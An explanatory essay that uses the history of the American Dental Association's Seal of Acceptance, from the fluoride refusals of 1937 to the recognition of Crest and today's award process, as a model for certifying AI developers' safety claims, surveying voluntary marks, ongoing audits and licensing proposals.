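# The American Dental Association's Seal of Acceptance as a model for certifying AI safety claims

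## What a product seal does, and why one is proposed for AI safety claims

A product seal is a mark that a seller may print on a product after an outside body has examined a claim about it and found the evidence good enough. The American Dental Association (ADA) has run such a scheme since 1931. Its Seal of Acceptance (the Seal) appears on toothpaste, toothbrushes, mouth rinses and sugarless gum. In recent years, researchers, legislators and companies have proposed that outside bodies also certify AI developers' claims that their systems are safe. How far the dental scheme can serve as a model depends first on what problem a seal solves.

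### Claims that a buyer cannot check

*Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) defines a credence good as one whose important properties consumers cannot detect even after consumption. By contrast, buyers can see a shirt's colour before paying and judge a soup's taste when they eat it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods to an older classification of goods in 1973, with repair services as a typical case. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) give the example of drivers who are advised to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The old part proves that the mechanic changed something, but a driver who knows nothing about engines still cannot tell whether it needed changing. Sellers do seem to use this advantage. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person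 was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

The quality of toothpaste is hidden in the same way. Someone who brushes for a year with a paste that promises to prevent decay, and gets no cavities, cannot tell whether the reason was the paste, their diet, the drinking water or luck. An honest manufacturer and a dishonest one can print the same claim on the tube, and customers can rarely tell the two apart from their own experience.

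This hurts honest sellers as well as buyers. Suppose a careful developer spends $80 to provide an AI assistant worth $100 to its user, and a careless developer spends $30 on one worth $40. If half the assistants on sale come from each and nobody can tell them apart, a buyer will offer at most the average value, $70. The careful developer then loses $10 on every sale and leaves the market, and the price falls to $40. The economist George Akerlof called this a market for lemons. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies his argument to AI. It argues that buyers discount all claims of responsibility equally, so a firm that pays for safety teams cannot charge more for the result.

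A seal that only careful developers can obtain lets buyers again distinguish careful developers' assistants from careless ones. The buyer will pay up to $100 for an assistant with the seal, and the careful developer stays in business if the review costs less than $20 a sale. This depends on buyers recognizing the seal and on the seal being accurate.

Some qualities are harder to certify correctly than others. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, reserve the word "credence" for attributes that emerge as a trend over many observations, such as bias in an AI system. An organised outsider can collect the data that a single user lacks. They call an attribute "Potemkin" when no amount of observation would let an outsider detect it because only insiders hold the information, such as how thoroughly a developer tested a system before release. A certifier, the body that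 sets or applies the requirements and grants the mark, therefore needs a laboratory and enough trials to assess bias, but needs access to the company to assess how thoroughly it tested a system. Cihon and colleagues also describe two ways a scheme can fail. The certifier may pass products that do not meet the criteria, or products may meet every criterion while the criteria do nothing to serve the scheme's purpose.

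### Certification and its neighbours

Cihon and colleagues define certification as the attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. In third-party certification, a body that is neither the seller nor the buyer attests to this in writing. The Energy Star label on an efficient refrigerator is a familiar example.

People loosely use the same name for several other kinds of checking. An auditor examines an organisation's records and conduct, usually over a set period, and writes a report, as an accounting firm does with a company's yearly accounts. A rating places products on a scale, such as the stars given to new cars in crash tests, and buyers decide how many are enough. A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, such as driving. In a self-declaration, the seller vouches for its own product. The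 CE mark on a kettle in the European Union is usually a self-declaration, since for most household appliances the manufacturer alone declares that the product follows the rules.

Certification can overlap with rating and licensing. LEED, a widely used scheme for green buildings, scores a building on points and then certifies it at one of four levels. A certificate becomes a licence once the law forbids releasing a product without it, as the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, notes of mandatory certification of AI systems.

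The Seal is third-party certification of a stated claim. A manufacturer submits laboratory or clinical data, and an expert panel, now called the Council on Scientific Affairs (the Council), decides whether the product is safe and works as claimed. According to the American Dental Association's *ADA Seal of Acceptance*, more than 400 products in 21 categories have earned the Seal. An award lasts five years, and the package must state the specific benefit that the Council accepted. Participation is voluntary, and toothpaste can legally be sold without the Seal. In ADA News' *What to know about ADA Seal*, Livia Tenuta, who chairs the Council's Seal subcommittee, explains that many dental products reach American shops as cosmetics, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses whether they cause harm but not whether they control disease. The Council's most famous decision, to recognize Crest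 toothpaste in 1960, concerned whether the product worked.

### What AI developers claim, and who checks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. There is no agreed cutoff. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who heads the frontier developer Google DeepMind, would use scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Others would use the amount of computing power used in training.

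An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might give an AI shopping assistant a thousand errands and count the purchases it makes without asking. Evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends to measure are still very hard to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

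A safety claim is a developer's public statement that an AI system will not cause a named harm, or that the risk of the harm is below some level. Some claims are narrow, such as "This assistant does not spend the user's money without confirmation", which describes behaviour that a tester can provoke and count. A claim such as "The risk of catastrophic harm from this model's misalignment is low" is much broader. It concerns rare and severe outcomes, and tests may not detect misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend.

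Developers publish their claims in a few standard documents. A system card, or model card, accompanies a new model and describes the model's test results and known limitations. A risk report gives the developer's overall judgement of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, and the reasoning behind it. A safety framework is a standing policy on how the developer will assess and manage severe risks. Existing California law requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditing by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

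Developers do most of the checking behind these documents themselves. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported that the leading companies run safety tests, some of them with outside "red teams" who try to make the system misbehave, and that customers and governments have to take the published account on trust. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Kahn that the companies "kind of write their own rules". A commentary in Fortune (2026) noted that the organisations that build the models also decide what counts as passing. Toothpaste manufacturers supply their own studies too, but the Council sets the requirements and judges the results.

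Lawmakers have started to bring in outside auditors. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, and California followed in September with two laws on AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One of them, SB 813, gives the state until January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of "independent verification organizations", bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The other creates a register of auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit checks whether a company obeys the law, whereas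 a seal would address whether a particular safety claim is true.

### Three answers

Could a mark like the Seal do for AI safety claims what it has done for toothpaste? People who write about outside checks on AI fall roughly into three camps, though they rarely consider dentistry.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues favour a voluntary mark. Writing for a body called the Digital Trust Council, they rated ten existing instruments of AI governance, from UNESCO's recommendation to companies' internal toolkits, and found only one, a Swiss consumer label, strong at signalling to the market. They argue that independent certification would fill the gap. To the objection that nobody has the means to measure trustworthiness, they reply that frontier developers already hold test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which a certifier could standardise and verify. To critics who would leave safety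 to the law, they reply that statutes arrive late. An encouraging precedent is SOC 2, a voluntary audit of data security that became close to compulsory once corporate customers demanded it of their suppliers. Some supporters also want a legal reward. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a campaign by the nonprofit Fathom for states to give some immunity from lawsuits to companies that prove they meet safety standards under a voluntary scheme. The SOC 2 precedent fits the narrow claim better than the broad one, because a company that buys data storage is itself harmed by a breach and so has a strong reason to insist on the audit, while most victims of a catastrophe would never have been customers in a position to demand one.

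A second group argues that certifiers should examine the company, and keep examining it for as long as it operates. Brundage founded an institute, AVERI, to press for this, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he wrote with more than 30 co-authors, makes the case most fully. The group objects to a product mark because models change after certification, and because a broad claim depends on matters no product test will reveal, such as how well the developer guards the model and how its staff respond to a warning sign. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, takes a similar approach. It would require very large developers to retain a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment of their governance, risk monitoring and mitigations, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects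 that under most such schemes the developer chooses and pays the body that checks it, a problem that applies to auditors and seals alike.

Members of the third camp want a public authority with the power to stop a release. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, another frontier developer, took this position in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory testing of the largest ones for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. The reason for this stricter rule is that a dangerous model can harm people who never chose to use it, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. A toothpaste that fails to win the Seal can stay on sale, but the worst likely result is a customer's bad teeth.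 Amodei would let private organisations do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them, so he disagrees with advocates of a voluntary mark less about who should test than about what should happen when a model fails.

Some critics reject the premise, shared by the first camp and the last two, that an outsider can reach a verdict at all. The Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, points to an investigation of one AI incident that used six days on site and roughly $400,000 in donated model access but yielded only preliminary answers. The group concludes that testing is good for finding and fixing faults, but that no amount of it will let a government certify a changing system as simply "safe". This argument has force against a seal for that broad claim, but much less against one that, like the dental Seal, names the single claim the certifier accepted.

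### Earlier comparisons

Nearly everyone in this debate argues from a precedent. Amodei cites the Federal Aviation Administration. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis cites FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates Wall Street under government oversight. Brundage, talking to Kahn, cited the independent laboratories that test vacuum cleaner batteries for fire risk. Contributors to Tech Policy Press have recommended TÜV, the German inspectors of steam boilers, as an example.

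In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, began the widest search for precedents by inviting paid case studies of standards in other fields to inform work on AI standards. Several dozen came in. The public list includes nuclear safeguards, bank capital rules, eco-labels, car crash tests and forest certification, but not the Seal. Its absence is a little surprising, since Karnofsky was especially interested in private, voluntary standards. But he also wanted examples with high stakes and auditors who expect to be deceived, and dentistry is less useful for those. No published comparison of the Seal with AI certification seems to exist, so anyone making one must draw on two separate literatures, on how dentists came to judge toothpaste and on how outsiders might check AI developers.

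## How fluoride toothpaste went from refusal in 1937 to acceptance in the 1960s

The Council refused to accept fluoride in toothpaste for more than twenty years before it recognized Crest. Fluoride toothpaste does prevent decay, but whether the refusal was a mistake depends on what the Council knew at each date and how well the pastes of the time worked.

### The refusals of 1937 and 1944

In 1937 the Council considered a dental preparation whose maker claimed it prevented decay. The Council called the use of fluoride in dentifrices (toothpastes and tooth powders) "unscientific and irrational" and opposed permitting it. According to CDEWorld's *A History and Update of Fluoride Dentifrices*, a training course for dentists, the Council was concerned about toxicity, the conditions of use, and how much fluoride the body would absorb. These concerns are connected, because a dentist can measure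 a dose, but a child at home can squeeze out any amount of toothpaste and swallow some of it.

Dentists then knew fluoride mainly as the cause of mottled enamel, a disfiguring discolouration of the teeth in children who grew up in some American towns. In 1931 researchers traced it to fluorine in the drinking water. *Fluorine and Dental Caries*, a review presented in 1947 by a research director at the manufacturer Lever Brothers, reports early findings that about 10% of children had the mildest form of mottling where the water contained one part per million (ppm) of fluorine, and 90% had a more definite form at 4 ppm. It also reports that in 1934 researchers found changes in the kidneys, testes and thyroids of rats that had consumed fluoride.

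There was less evidence of a benefit, and it came from drinking water. In 1916 Black and McKay reported that mottled teeth decayed less often than normal ones. A 1928 study found decay just as frequent in fluoride areas, though less extensive, and a 1936 study found no correlation between the severity of mottling and the number of decayed areas. Apparently nobody specifically proposed that fluorine prevents decay until 1937, the year of the refusal. The early studies also suggested that fluorine in water worked while the teeth were still forming, whereas toothpaste touches teeth that have already come through. Experiments did not show that finished enamel takes up fluoride from a solution until 1939.

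The case for fluoride improved soon after the refusal. Time magazine reported on an experiment in which Sidney Finn, a dentist at the University of Rochester, fed rats coarsely ground corn, which rots their teeth. All 90 rats in one group developed large cavities. Another 45 ate the same corn but had their teeth bathed once a day in weak potassium fluoride, and they had 70% less decay. But a 1940 editorial in the ADA's own journal, while granting that fluorine slightly slows decay, judged the harm "too serious to be counterbalanced" by such a doubtful benefit.

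In 1944 the Council refused again. *How a Nutritional Deficiency Became Treated with Fluoride* (Hujoel, 2021), an article strongly critical of the ADA, reproduces the Council's statement on foods, drugs, mouthwashes and dentifrices with added fluoride. The Council called their routine use by dentists or the public "not justified because of their questionable value" and their potential for harm once absorbed. It then accepted no claim that any toothbrush, toothpaste or rinse prevented decay, so it was not singling out fluoride. Fluoride was nonetheless a respectable research subject by that time. *Dentistry in the United States of America* (1945), a collection from the United States Office of War Information, reprints two papers on preventing decay with fluorine that Basil Bibby had published in the ADA's journal in February and March 1944.

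By this time tooth decay had become a national concern. President Roosevelt said in 1941 that over 20% of the men called up for military service were rejected because of dental problems. In 1945 Grand Rapids, Michigan, began adding fluoride to its drinking water, with nearby Muskegon as the comparison. Two years later, under pressure from the ADA's leadership, the Council changed its position on fluoride solutions applied by dentists, but it still did not accept fluoride in toothpaste. The Lever Brothers researcher agreed with that distinction in a review that same year, concluding that the benefit of fluoride in a dentifrice was not established, that the dangers could not be ignored, and that fluoride should for the present stay under strict clinical supervision. Lever Brothers later sold a fluoride toothpaste, so its researcher had no obvious commercial reason to be so cautious.

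### Why the first fluoride pastes failed

Researchers tested about eight early pastes that combined sodium fluoride with an abrasive containing calcium. None of the pastes reduced decay significantly.

The most likely explanation is chemical. Toothpaste needs an abrasive to polish the teeth, and the usual abrasives were calcium compounds such as chalk. Fluoride protects a tooth only while it is free to react with the enamel, that is, as separate fluoride ions. In the tube those ions met calcium first:

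Ca²⁺ + 2F⁻ → CaF₂

The resulting calcium fluoride does not react with the enamel surface. A laboratory could have measured the full amount of fluoride in such a paste, and the manufacturer could truthfully have printed "contains fluoride" on the tube, but little of the fluoride would have reached the teeth in a useful form.

The Lever Brothers review came close to predicting this. One researcher had found that guinea pigs survived twice the usual fatal dose of fluorine if they also ate calcium carbonate or magnesium oxide, and had argued that fluoride in a dentifrice might therefore be safe. The review countered that a substance that makes fluoride harder to absorb might reduce its effect on decay by just as much. This may explain why the early pastes did not work, and it may also have made them safer than the Council feared.

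### The Indiana paste

Three chemists at Indiana University solved the problem. Joseph Muhler had trained as a dentist and took his doctorate under Harry Day, who taught biochemistry to dental students. William Nebergall joined them in 1949. The American Chemical Society's *Crest* says Muhler ground up tooth samples and treated them with more than 300 fluoride compounds to find the one that best protected enamel from acid. Stannous fluoride (SnF₂), a compound of tin and fluorine, did better than all the others, including the sodium fluoride that dentists then used. Rats and hamsters treated with it had far fewer cavities than untreated animals.

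Even a better fluoride needed an abrasive that would not react with it. Procter & Gamble (P&G), a soap manufacturer that wanted a fluoride toothpaste, had the same problem with its own experimental pastes. Verling Votaw, its head of product research, heard Muhler speak at a dental convention in Chicago, and the company agreed to fund the laboratory from 1949 in return for the right to make and sell any resulting product. Muhler, his team and the university would share in the patent income.

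The team then tried more than 500 combinations of fluorides and polishing agents, without success. In 1950 Nebergall heard a colleague mention that heating makes solids less reactive. He put the ingredients of an ordinary polishing agent in an oven and accidentally left them there overnight. The fluoride no longer combined with the heated abrasive, because strong heat turns ordinary calcium phosphate into calcium pyrophosphate (Ca₂P₂O₇), which releases much less calcium to react with the fluoride. P&G sold the combination as "Fluoristan".

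The Council had objected to fluoride as an ingredient, but fluoride turned out to be useless in one toothpaste and effective in another, depending on the other ingredients. Judging a claim about decay therefore required testing the finished product on people.

### The trials behind the decision

Muhler began testing the paste on the people of Bloomington, Indiana, in 1951. P&G funded the trials, and the state's dental health division and local school officials helped recruit children. Parents and university students then joined too, and about a third of the city eventually took part. By 1955 P&G had supplied more than 100,000 tubes, and the researchers had examined over 9,000 mouths and taken over 60,000 X-rays. Nobody supervised the brushing. The dentist told the children to brush as they normally did and to return for a check-up after six months. According to the American Chemical Society,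 users of the stannous fluoride paste developed a third fewer cavities than the control group.

P&G advertised the results of individual trials, and the percentages varied a lot. In a launch-era advertisement, P&G gave a range of 21 to 49%. Crest commercials from around 1960 presented three trials one after another, and P&G cited two more in an advertisement explaining the ADA's decision.

| Who took part | How they brushed | Length | Fewer cavities than with ordinary paste |
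|---|---|---|---|
| Older children, Indiana | At home, as usual | 1 year | 49% |
| Grammar school children | At home, as usual | 2 years | 25% |
| People in a home test | At home, as usual | 1 year | 36% |
| People in another home test | At home, as usual | 2 years | 34% |
| Cadets, Howe Military School | Three times a day | 2 years | 45% |

Another P&G commercial put the Howe figure at 46%. It also shows that the trial was well designed. The control group used the same toothpaste without the Fluoristan, and the narrator, a former cadet, recalls learning only later which paste he had used. If the cadets did not know, expecting Crest to work could not have made its users brush harder. In the home trials people brushed as they pleased, so those results are a better guide to what a customer would get.

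These percentages are what dental researchers call prevented fractions. A prevented fraction is the share of new decay that a treatment avoids:

prevented fraction = (new decay in the control group − new decay in the test group) ÷ new decay in the control group

Researchers usually measure new decay by counting the tooth surfaces per child that become decayed, missing or filled during a trial. The commercials gave only percentages, but suppose, for illustration, that children on ordinary paste in the one-year trial with the 49% result developed an average of 4 such surfaces each. The Crest group would then have averaged 2.04, or about two fewer per child. Among children who developed only one new damaged surface a year, the same 49% reduction would have spared each of them about half a surface. Parents therefore can't tell from the prevented fraction how much difference the toothpaste will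 make unless they also know how much decay to expect without it.

Reviewers of toothpaste trials have continued to use this measure. The Cochrane Collaboration, which pools the results of medical trials, used it in *Fluoride toothpastes for preventing dental caries in children and adolescents*, a review of trials that followed children up to age 16 for at least a year. A second Cochrane review, *Fluoride toothpastes of different concentrations for preventing dental caries*, confirmed that fluoride toothpaste prevents decay in children and adolescents, but found a statistically significant benefit only at fluoride concentrations of 1,000 ppm and above.

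P&G led its advertising with 49%, the highest figure it had. The American Chemical Society gives a reduction of one third for the Bloomington study as a whole, and the grammar school trial found 25%, which in the illustration above would spare each child one surface a year instead of two. A customer who expected a 49% reduction would probably have seen a smaller one.

The people who ran the trials also had an interest in the outcome. Muhler stood to earn money from the patent, and the statisticians at Ohio State University worked under Arthur Radike, a professor who was also a P&G researcher. The effect was still real, and more than 40 clinical trials of stannous fluoride pastes confirmed it, according to a CDEWorld course. One of the course's two writers had retired from P&G and the other had consulted for the company, but the second Cochrane review supports the same conclusion for fluoride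 toothpaste in general.

### What the Council granted in 1960

Two parts of the usual account need correcting: that the ADA put its Seal on Crest in 1960, and that fluoride toothpaste reached the American public only afterward.

Crest was on sale nationally for four and a half years before the Council approved it, and the Council had no power to prevent that. The FDA cleared it in 1955, and according to *A-Z Fundamentals of Dentifrice*, a course on P&G's website for dentists, the company sold it in test markets that year and nationally from January 1956. P&G was also telling television viewers about the trials before the Council's approval.

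The ADA also could not remove pastes that did not work. The N.Z. Press Association's *Toothpastes Fail Tests* reported that, as late as 1970, the FDA found that eight of ten popular toothpastes and powders did not live up to their makers' claims about decay. One of the eight, Kolynos, was a fluoride toothpaste. The FDA gave the makers 30 days to substantiate their claims or lose marketing approval.

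P&G asked Muhler to seek the ADA's recognition on its behalf. He spent five years running the trials the ADA required and going over the studies with it. On August 1, 1960, the Council announced that it "recognized the usefulness of the dentifrice" in preventing decay. The longer statement that P&G quoted for years was also careful. As quoted in the company's commercials, the Council found that Crest had been shown to be effective and "can be of significant value" to people who also clean their teeth conscientiously and see a dentist regularly.

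This statement names one benefit, attaches conditions to it, and gives no percentage. It does not compare Crest with any other toothpaste or advise anyone to buy it. In one commercial, a couple from Minnesota ask what "recognized effective" means, and the presenter replies that dental authorities "certainly aren't telling you to use Crest". P&G made the bolder claims itself. In another P&G commercial, the boy from the one-year trial reports 49% fewer cavities, and the announcer immediately says that such results show why the ADA recognizes Crest. A viewer could easily have concluded that the ADA had endorsed the 49% figure.

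Crest also received only the lower of two grades in 1960. The Council placed it in category B, which meant provisional acceptance, and moved it up to category A in 1964 after further studies. The higher grade brought a listing in *Accepted Dental Remedies*, the Council's reference book for dentists. The two grades explain why CDEWorld and the P&G course date the Seal to 1960, whereas the American Dental Association's *ADA Seal Timeline* dates the first Seal for a fluoride toothpaste to 1964. P&G's commercials fit the association's dating. The ones above use the phrase "recognized effective", and Crest appears as the toothpaste with "the seal and statement" accepted by the Council only in what seems to be a later one.

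With two grades, the Council could publish a favourable finding before it was fully satisfied. P&G could advertise that finding and still had a reason to pay for more trials. But few customers can have known that a B differed from an A, and almost all of Crest's commercial gain came while it had only the B.

### What recognition was worth

The trial results did little for Crest's sales before 1960. A 1958 market survey, two years after the national launch, found that fluoride toothpaste had hardly affected market shares.

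Time's *Advertising* (1964) reported that Crest doubled its sales within a year of the Council's decision and went on to overtake Colgate Dental Cream, the longtime leader. Fluoride toothpastes grew from 12% of the market in 1960 to 35% in 1964, when Crest alone had 30% of the market. Industry sales were $320 million a year, so each percentage point was worth roughly $3 million. A few fringe brands left the market, and the rest raised their advertising budgets and looked for fluoride pastes of their own.

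The company's accounts agree that Crest's sales rose after the decision. In an article on the history of its factories, P&G (2026) reports that Crest's market share rose from about 12% to nearly 20% within a few months. P&G also writes there that demand surged a hundredfold, but that cannot describe sales, since a rise from 12% to 20% is less than a doubling. Crest says on its website that sales nearly tripled within two years of the decision and that it was the country's best-selling toothpaste by 1962.

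Comparing shares before and after 1960 can mislead, because market shares drift for many reasons. Wichern and Jones (1977), in *Assessing the Impact of Market Disturbances Using Intervention Analysis*, used a statistical method designed for this problem on the shares of Crest and Colgate from 1958 to 1963. In an intervention analysis, the analyst first models how a series moves when nothing special happens, then estimates how far it shifts at a known date. A simple version for weekly market share is

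share in week *t* = ω × *S* + *N*

where *S* is 0 before the Council's announcement and 1 afterwards, and *N* is the share's ordinary movement. For toothpaste, a reasonable model of *N* starts from the previous week's share and treats most of each week's surprise as temporary. The number ω (omega) is then the lasting change in the level of the series. A company that was already growing steadily would show a rising *N* and a small ω.

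Fitting a model of this type to the weekly data gives a lasting gain of about 19 percentage points for Crest and a lasting loss of about 11 points for Colgate. The standard errors are roughly 4 and 3 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for either change. The gain is also close to the 18-point difference between the 12% that Time reported for fluoride pastes in 1960 and the 30% it reported for Crest in 1964. Since Crest gained more than Colgate lost, some of Crest's new customers must have come from smaller brands.

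The method is less able to identify what caused the change. Wichern and Jones accurately describe the event under study as P&G's promotion of the endorsement, since the endorsement and the promotion started together. A variable that switches from 0 to 1 in August 1960 captures the combined effect of the Council's judgement, the commercials that quoted it and any increase in the advertising budget. It cannot show how many people would have changed brands if the Council had published its finding and P&G had not promoted it.

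Before 1960, P&G was already advertising the same toothpaste with the same sort of trial results, including the 49% figure, with little effect on the market. The main change in August 1960 was the ADA's recognition. Customers had probably discounted the company's account of its own trials, as buyers do when every brand makes similar promises, and believed it once a body of dentists confirmed it. Through advertising, millions of people then learned of a decision that would otherwise have reached mainly readers of a dental journal. Recognition and advertising were probably both necessary, although a large enough rise in P&G's advertising spending in 1960 would weaken this argument.

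Crest was also the only toothpaste that the ADA recognized as effective against cavities, as its commercials pointed out, until Colgate's Cue received the same recognition in 1964. Later in the decade, the Council recognized four stannous fluoride toothpastes, according to *Eighteenth Medal Award*, a speech to the Society of Cosmetic Chemists. Part of P&G's gain came from being first, so later holders of a mark cannot expect the same.

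The competition that followed Crest's success mattered more to the public than the success itself. CDEWorld reports that brands sold mainly on their health benefits grew from 14% of the American market in 1960 to 60% in 1985, while brands sold on cosmetic benefits fell from almost 70% to 11%. The Council never required manufacturers to add fluoride, but they did so because they had watched Crest take Colgate's customers.

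### Whether the refusal of 1937 was an error

A certifier has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim for the product on offer. In 1937 it did not, although the Council would have been wrong to conclude that fluoride in toothpaste could never prevent decay. No trials of fluoride pastes had been run yet, and the evidence from drinking water was mixed and concerned teeth that were still forming. When researchers later tested pastes with sodium fluoride and calcium abrasives, they found no significant benefit. Had the Council accepted the claim in 1937, it would most likely have put its mark on toothpastes that did not prevent decay.

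The Council was partly lucky in its refusal. It objected to fluoride because of toxicity, use and absorption, and did not foresee that the abrasive would bind the fluoride. Its concern about swallowing was reasonable, though, and the second Cochrane review still advises weighing the benefit of stronger pastes for children under six against the risk of mottled teeth. The Council had not always been so strict. In 1930 it accepted cod liver oil as an aid against decay based on two or three small trials.

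The 1937 decision is easier to defend than its wording. "Unscientific and irrational" suggests that the idea was foolish, but researchers had been reporting since 1916 that stained teeth seemed to resist decay. "Not shown" would have justified the same refusal and made clear to manufacturers what was missing. The harsher phrase may have discouraged some of them, although Bibby and others went on testing fluoride. The wording of the 1944 statement, "questionable value", was better. But that statement also covered fluoride applied by dentists, and the Council had to withdraw that part within three years.

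If the Council's caution harmed the public, it probably did so between 1954, when researchers published the first successful trial of the Indiana paste, and 1960. An effective toothpaste was on national sale for most of that time, but few people bought it. Earlier recognition would have spared some children cavities, but it would have rested on fewer trials, nearly all from a team with a financial stake in the result. The Council could have shortened the wait by granting the provisional B sooner, since that grade existed for products with good evidence and studies still to finish.

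## How the Seal is awarded today

The ADA publishes requirements for each type of product, so a company can find out what it has to prove before it applies for the Seal. The Council normally considers only products that a company may already sell to the public under federal law.

### What the law already requires of toothpaste

The FDA treats a toothpaste meant to prevent disease as a drug and one meant only to clean or beautify as a cosmetic, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration and American Dental Association*, a 2014 review by Curro and Burrell. The claims on the label can establish the intended use, so a paste that "helps prevent cavities" is a drug and one that only whitens teeth is a cosmetic. Burrell was formerly the Council's senior director and Colgate-Palmolive paid for the review, so it is well informed about the Seal but unlikely to be critical of it.

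A company can sell an ordinary fluoride toothpaste without individual FDA approval if it follows a monograph, a public rulebook for one class of non-prescription drugs. The monograph lists the permitted active ingredients, their concentrations and the wording of the label. The FDA published its final monograph on products against tooth decay in the Federal Register (1995), the government's official journal. The permitted fluoride compounds are sodium fluoride, sodium monofluorophosphate and stannous fluoride, the compound in the original Crest. The monograph also requires an animal test for each new fluoride formula, a rule that manufacturers wanted the FDA to reconsider, according to The Tan Sheet's *Animal Caries Testing Requirement Reevaluation Urged By CHPA/CTFA*. It does not require a trial in people, and most toothpastes on the market have never had one of their own.

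A company that wants to use an active ingredient outside the monograph must file a new drug application, and the FDA reviews clinical trials of that product before it goes on sale. CDEWorld's *Fundamentals of Dentifrice* describes such applications as uncommon for toothpaste.

Accounts of the Seal tend to blur these two routes. *What does it take to earn the American Dental Association Seal* (Nguyen, 2022) reports that products must already have FDA approval before the ADA will consider them. For most fluoride toothpastes, this can only mean that they follow the monograph. The FDA does not test toothpastes to check that they do (ADA, *Toothpastes*). An ordinary fluoride toothpaste can therefore be sold without anyone outside the company having checked its data, and the Council's review provides that check. The Seal adds even more to mouth rinses sold as cosmetics, since the FDA checks those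 only for harm.

### Choosing a category and its claim

The company next chooses a category of product. The choice also settles what it may claim, since the ADA has fixed the wording for each category. Some examples:

| Type of product | Claim the company may print with the Seal |
|---|---|
| Fluoride toothpaste | Helps prevent cavities |
| Sugar-free chewing gum | Helps prevent cavities when chewed for 20 minutes after eating |
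| Toothpaste for sensitive teeth | Helps reduce tooth sensitivity |
| Sports mouthguard | Helps protect teeth from impact trauma during sports |
| Drinking water filter | Effective water filter that does not remove fluoride from water |

None of the claims gives a percentage or ranks one brand above another. The wording of some claims closely matches the evidence. A mouthwash may carry the claim that it reduces gingivitis, an inflammation of the gums, if researchers measured gingivitis across the whole mouth. If they examined only the gums between the teeth, the claim has to include the words "between teeth".

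The ADA usually cites 21 categories, but its current table has 22 rows, including a new one for prescription-strength fluoride toothpaste for home use. According to ADA News, before adding a category the Council considers whether it offers patients a clear health benefit and whether there is enough science to judge the products. In 2017, for example, it introduced requirements for products that protect enamel from the acids in food and drink. The first toothpaste to meet them won the Seal that November.

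The ADA publishes the full requirements and a shorter checklist for each category. In spring 2026 it invited dentists, other health professionals, patients and organisations to comment on the requirements for 21 categories, including fluoride toothpaste. The comment period lasted about 30 days and closed on April 24. The ADA said it had revised the guidelines on clinical trials for clarity and consistency, which suggests that it mostly changed the wording rather than the standard.

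### Who produces the evidence

The applicant submits laboratory or clinical data, a list of ingredients, and evidence that its factories follow Good Manufacturing Practices, a set of federal rules on quality control. According to *A-Z Fundamentals of Dentifrice*, some claimed benefits require at least two well-controlled clinical trials that follow the ADA's protocols, while for others the ADA accepts a specified series of laboratory tests.

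If a product has several claims, the company has to prove each one separately. Decisions in Dentistry's *Procter & Gamble Toothpaste Designed to Prevent and Reduce Enamel Erosion* (2017) reported that a version of Crest, the first product in the erosion category, was also the first to earn the Seal for seven benefits at once. P&G could not have used its evidence on cavities to support the claim about erosion.

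The manufacturer pays for the studies, but an independent laboratory is supposed to carry them out, according to *The ADA Seal of Acceptance*, a 2019 article in Dimensions of Dental Hygiene that the ADA sponsored and a consultant to the programme wrote. A laboratory is only partly independent when its client wants a particular result, and the ADA has three safeguards against the client's influence.

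Applicants must disclose any past, present or expected financial arrangement between the company and the investigators, including consulting fees, research grants and interests in the product. If the Council thinks such a tie casts doubt on the data, it can reject them, analyse them further or demand additional independent studies. Under this rule P&G would have had to declare Muhler's share of the patent income on Crest, and the Council could have asked for trials by other investigators.

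The ADA can also test a product itself. Curro and Burrell write that it does this especially where a technical standard applies, as with toothpaste.

Since 2019 the ADA has also vetted the laboratories. Its reviewers inspect the premises and check the staff's training, experience, and accuracy in collecting data. In April 2025 it invited dental schools to apply, according to ADA News' *ADA invites dental schools to become testing sites for potential Seal products*. The ADA now lists two qualified sites, the University of Pennsylvania for clinical trials and Tufts University for clinical and laboratory work. Manufacturers don't have to use them, but those that do avoid any extra confirmatory testing. Vetting gives the Council better reason to trust a laboratory's methods, but manufacturers still choose and hire the site and negotiate its fee directly.

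### The requirements for fluoride toothpaste

Suppose a company wants to print "Helps prevent cavities" on a new fluoride toothpaste. The paste must first comply with a technical standard for toothpaste, ANSI/ADA Standard No. 130. ADA's *Dentifrices* summarises its limits:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Total fluoride | At most 0.15% by mass, or 1,500 parts per million |
| Fluoride in one container | At most 300 mg |
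| Heavy metals | At most 20 mg per kg |
| Acidity | pH below 10.5 |
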